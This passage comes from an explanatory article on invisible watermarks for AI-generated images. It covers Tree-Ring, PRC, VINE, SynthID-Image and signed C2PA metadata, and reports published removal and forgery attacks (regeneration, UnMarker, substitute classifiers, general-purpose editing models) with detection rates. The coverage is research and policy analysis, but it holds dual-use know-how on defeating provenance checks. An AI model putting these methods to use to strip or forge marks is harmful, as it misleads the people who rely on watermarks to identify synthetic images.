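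Removing a mark has also become easier for people without special skills. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, prompted general-purpose image editing models to clean up the picture. At a 1% false positive rate, Tree-Ring's detector caught 79% of images edited by the best open model and 68% of those edited by a commercial one, compared with 96% of those altered by a version of UnMarker without cropping. With cropping, UnMarker did better than the commercial model, leaving 18% of images detectable compared with 56%.

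The commercial model's pictures looked clean but were not exact copies. A picture of a white tiger wearing a crown kept its subject but differed visibly from the original.

### Designs made in reply

A substitute classifier can learn to spot a watermark only if marked images differ detectably from unmarked ones. Sam Gunn, Xuandong Zhao (of the regeneration attack) and Dawn Song designed the PRC watermark, named after pseudorandom codes, to prevent this. It sets the starting noise with a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient classifier can tell the marked images from unmarked ones.

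Making the mark hard to find doesn't stop regeneration, which can remove it without finding it. Pleimling and colleagues, who did not design PRC, tested it on 500 images with a threshold that allowed one false positive in 100,000. Regeneration with the open model that best preserved the pictures cut detection from 100% to 25.8%. Applying a commercial model to 100 of the images that had kept their marks lowered the overall rate to 6%. Even the 2023 method, regeneration with an autoencoder, left only 31.2% detectable, though the results were blurrier. With a looser threshold, the detector would have caught more of the attacked images.

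Other watermarks may be easier to spot than their designers intend. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026), a simple classifier identified which scheme had marked an image, without access to the detector or the key. An attacker who knows the scheme can then overwrite the mark with whichever second watermark damages it most. The classifier's success against other schemes would not contradict PRC's guarantee, which rests on cryptography.

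Arabi, Feuer and colleagues, who had warned that Tree-Ring's systematic shift could help attackers, proposed a two-stage scheme in *Hidden in the Noise*. The key is the starting noise itself, drawn from a large secret collection. Comparing an image with the whole collection would be slow, so the generator adds a pattern that identifies a group of noises. The detector finds the group first, then looks for the exact noise within it. Most of the signal is ordinary noise, but many images still share the group pattern.

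VINE, a pixel-level mark, was designed to withstand regeneration. Image editors and generative models tend to rewrite fine detail, so VINE hides its signal in the low frequencies, the broad, slowly varying parts of the picture. Pleimling and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images at a 0.1% false positive rate and found that the idea partly worked, since the best open model lowered detection only to 87.8%. But the mark was concentrated near the edges, and trimming less than 1% of the picture from the border reduced detection to 6.6%. They still consider low frequencies promising if a designer can spread the mark more evenly.

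SERUM, a design from March 2026, also aims to survive regeneration. Its detector recognised over 99% of marked images after several regeneration attacks, but 58% after the harshest. SERUM appeared too late for Pleimling and colleagues to test. PRC had also withstood removal attacks until they tested it with newer models, so SERUM's detection rates may fall too.

An and colleagues suggested combining marks with different weaknesses. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), a design from November, applies this idea against UnMarker by putting one mark in the low frequencies and another in the high ones. UnMarker already has a separate stage for each, so marking both ranges is not enough to defeat it. But the combination can force the attacker to run both stages on every picture, which leaves less room to keep the damage invisible.

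Designers can also include a known attack in the process that creates the mark. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with SIREN, a hidden coating that lets artists check whether someone has trained a model on their pictures. Even with this change, their attack reduced detection from 99% to zero.

### Traces left by removal

Researchers reported in May 2026 that removing a watermark can leave detectable traces. Saberi and colleagues had seen something similar in their substitute-model attack, where the changes needed to defeat a given watermark followed roughly the same pattern from picture to picture. A platform that knew the pattern could search for it even after the watermark was gone.

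Such traces show that someone has processed a picture, which is weaker evidence than a watermark. People use general-purpose image-editing models on their own photographs for innocent reasons, and a genuine photograph cleaned up this way could carry the same traces as an AI image whose watermark has been removed.

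## What is known about the watermarks companies use

Most of the attacks described so far worked on watermarks whose code anyone can download. Companies keep their code secret, so outsiders have to rely on whatever detector a company offers, and until recently few people could use one. The proofs are also hard to apply without the unmarked versions of a company's pictures, which outsiders rarely have.

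The best-documented commercial watermark is SynthID-Image, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2023. Two years later, its developers described the design, the attacks they worry about and some of their tests.

### How SynthID-Image works

Like StegaStamp, SynthID-Image is a pixel-level watermark with an encoder and a decoder trained together. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, set out the problem that the two networks learn to solve:

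minimise E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is an image, f is the encoder, g is the decoder and τ is a random edit, such as a crop or compression. The loss ℓ penalizes missing a marked image or flagging an unmarked one, and E averages it over many images and edits. The last condition keeps d, the visible difference between the image and its marked copy, below a limit ε. Raising ε makes the mark more robust but easier to see.

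The formula averages over random edits, so a decoder that scores well on it may still fail against an edit an attacker chooses. Gowal and colleagues call training against the worst case "largely unsolved". They settled for resisting attackers who have limited computing power and cannot see inside the system.

Google considered marks set during generation, like Tree-Ring, but decided against them mainly for practical reasons. It has many image models and keeps replacing them, so marks tied to particular models would require a growing collection of detectors. Tree-Ring's detector also has to run a diffusion model backwards for every image, which takes a lot of computation if platforms are to check most of the pictures shared on the web. But Zhao and colleagues' proof applies most strongly to marks added after generation, like SynthID-Image.

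Gowal and colleagues expect attackers to try to remove the mark or forge it on someone else's picture. They list the same tools academic attackers used: small adversarial changes, substitute models and regeneration. To counter forgery, they train the encoder to fit each mark to its picture, so that a mark copied from one picture should not work on another. They report that they tested and ensured robustness to "weak" regeneration attacks, such as those using autoencoders, but they give no figures and make no such statement about diffusion models. They write that "achieving perfect security is impossible," so they tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

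Google can update the decoder when a new attack appears, but it cannot change the watermarks in pictures already published. A weakness in an early version could therefore persist for years.

### Google's own tests

The published results are for SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, not for the version in Google's own products. Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 ordinary edits, including rotation, blur, photo filters and text overlays. They set each detector's threshold to give 0.1% false positives on average over the harshest edits. The table compares detection rates for SynthID-O, StegaStamp and WAM, an open watermark from Meta that came second overall.

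| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 30, random strength | 99.98% | 90.6% | 72.5% |
| All 30, harshest strength | 99.7% | 83.4% | 66.7% |
| Noise, harshest strength | 99.96% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotation, cropping and other spatial edits, harshest strength | 99.97% | 76.0% | 15.6% |
| Several edits combined, harshest strength | 98.1% | 56.0% | 27.5% |

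Human raters also searched marked and unmarked pictures for visible flaws. SynthID-O added the fewest of any method tested, and StegaStamp added the most.

These results are strong, but none of the 30 edits was designed to remove a watermark. StegaStamp does badly here because of spatial edits, but it withstood regeneration attacks better than most competing methods.

Tracing a picture to a particular customer is harder than detecting its watermark. SynthID-O can carry a 136-bit message, and after the harshest combinations of edits its decoder read 89% of the bits correctly. That leaves about 14 wrong bits in a typical message, so a company would need to include redundancy in the message to identify the customer reliably.

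Gowal and colleagues do not publish the networks, their weights or the training data. They also give no detection rates for the mark in Google's own products, or for any mark after a removal attack. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the tests or calculate what the theorems imply for SynthID.

### Wider use and public detectors

By October 2025, Google had used SynthID-Image on more than ten billion images and video frames. A year later, the company reported a total of over 180 billion images and videos, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). The exact growth rate can't be calculated from these figures because the first counts individual video frames and the second apparently counts whole videos.

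Part of the growth comes from other companies. On 19 May 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that images made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface would carry SynthID. OpenAI did not say which variant of SynthID it would use. Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA among Google's other partners.

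Access to detectors has widened too. At first Google let only selected testers use its detector. In November 2025 it let everyone check images for Google's mark in the Gemini app (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). OpenAI opened a checker for its own images in May 2026. On 7 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public worldwide. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

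A public detector allows independent testing, but it also lets attackers check whether an attack has worked. In the NeurIPS removal challenge, contestants removed watermarks with at most five score checks a day. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the rate of queries as one defence. Such limits have become more important since July 2026, when OpenAI began letting developers build its checks into their own software.

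Since August 2026, Gemini users have also been able to turn off the visible mark on their pictures. Viewers of those pictures then depend on someone checking for the invisible mark.

### Tests by outsiders

In a hands-on test of SynthID published by Ars Technica in 2026, ordinary edits reportedly barely weakened the watermark, but passing the picture through another AI model broke it. This is what the theorems and laboratory attacks suggest would happen to a pixel-level watermark. By then anyone could query Google's real detector through Gemini, so a tester did not need a substitute. A journalist's trial can show that removal is possible, but not how often it works. A French account, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, also describes the watermark as particularly resistant to editing and compression, and lists poor compatibility between platforms as a limitation.

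Kassis and Hengartner's university makes a much broader claim for their attack, UnMarker. According to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, it can remove any AI image watermark, even if the attacker doesn't know whether an image has one. Their tests on open schemes do not show that it works on every image, and those tests did not include SynthID.

According to *Developer claims Google SynthID watermark can be copied or weakened*, a developer using the name Aloshdenny claimed in April 2026 to have figured out how parts of SynthID work and to be able to weaken or copy the watermark. Google replied that the developer's tool could not reliably remove it.

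### Is a removable mark worth having?

Soheil Feizi, whose group published one of the 2023 attacks, told Wired that October that no reliable watermarking existed at that point. His group had not tested SynthID.

Google has promised less than Feizi was asking for. When it introduced SynthID, Google DeepMind (2023) said the watermark should remain detectable after filters, colour changes and compression. The following year, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" and called it a building block for better identification tools. Both can be right, because Feizi was talking about adversaries and Google mostly about everyday edits.

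Other researchers defend removable marks because many people who misuse AI images are careless or casual and won't try to remove them. This seems right, but the benefit depends on how much effort removal takes, and general-purpose image editors have already reduced that effort for several published marks. Watermarking also can't help identify images from generators that don't use it. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, cite a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

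People may also read too much into the results. Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that these tools may leave the public worse off by creating false confidence in content marked as genuine. OpenAI tries to avoid one version of this mistake by drawing no conclusion about whether its tools made a picture when its checker finds no watermark or metadata.

### Adding signed metadata

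Companies increasingly combine watermarks with signed metadata, a record attached to the image file that describes how the image was made or edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A cryptographic signature identifies who signed the record and reveals any later change to it.

Metadata can hold far more detail than a watermark, but a screenshot, a change of format or an upload to another site can strip it. A watermark stays in the pixels through most such handling. OpenAI had attached C2PA metadata to its images since 2024, and said it added SynthID because metadata can be lost in these ways.

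Gowal and colleagues suggest a third check, in which the company stores a numerical summary of every picture it generates and compares suspicious images with this database. This method is more prone to false alarms than to misses, and the false alarms increase as the database grows. Requiring both a watermark and a database match would make forgery harder, because a forger would have to copy the mark onto a picture that resembles one the company had generated.

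Combining watermarks with signed metadata doesn't help much if nobody compares the results. In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues showed that an AI-generated image can carry a valid C2PA record that mentions only ordinary editing, while its watermark identifies it as AI-made. Each check passes on its own. This takes no forgery, because the C2PA standard does not require the signer to disclose that AI made the image. The signature proves who made the record and that nobody has altered it, but not that the record is true or complete.

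Researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and marked them with Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta. They then built test sets with different combinations of watermark and metadata, and put some marked images through compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot. A procedure that read the watermark and metadata together classified all 3,500 test images correctly.

That perfect score shows that software can easily spot the contradiction while the watermark survives. The tests did not involve SynthID or any attempt to remove the mark. If an attacker removed it, the image would carry only the misleading record, and the procedure would treat it like a genuine photograph with valid credentials. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the watermark's absence can be observed after removal, but genuine photographs have no AI watermark either. They also signed the records with a self-issued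 certificate, which a checker might reject if it accepts only recognised issuers.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply in August 2026. It requires AI output to be "detectable as artificially generated" (quoted in Goedecke, 2026, *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*). The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but the article sets no maximum miss rate and lists no attacks that a mark must survive. Under the feasibility condition, a company does not break the law merely because someone can remove its watermark, but it may have to strengthen it as better designs become practical. Google announced on 24 July 2026 that it was signing the code of practice that accompanies Article 50, which companies can use voluntarily to show that they comply.
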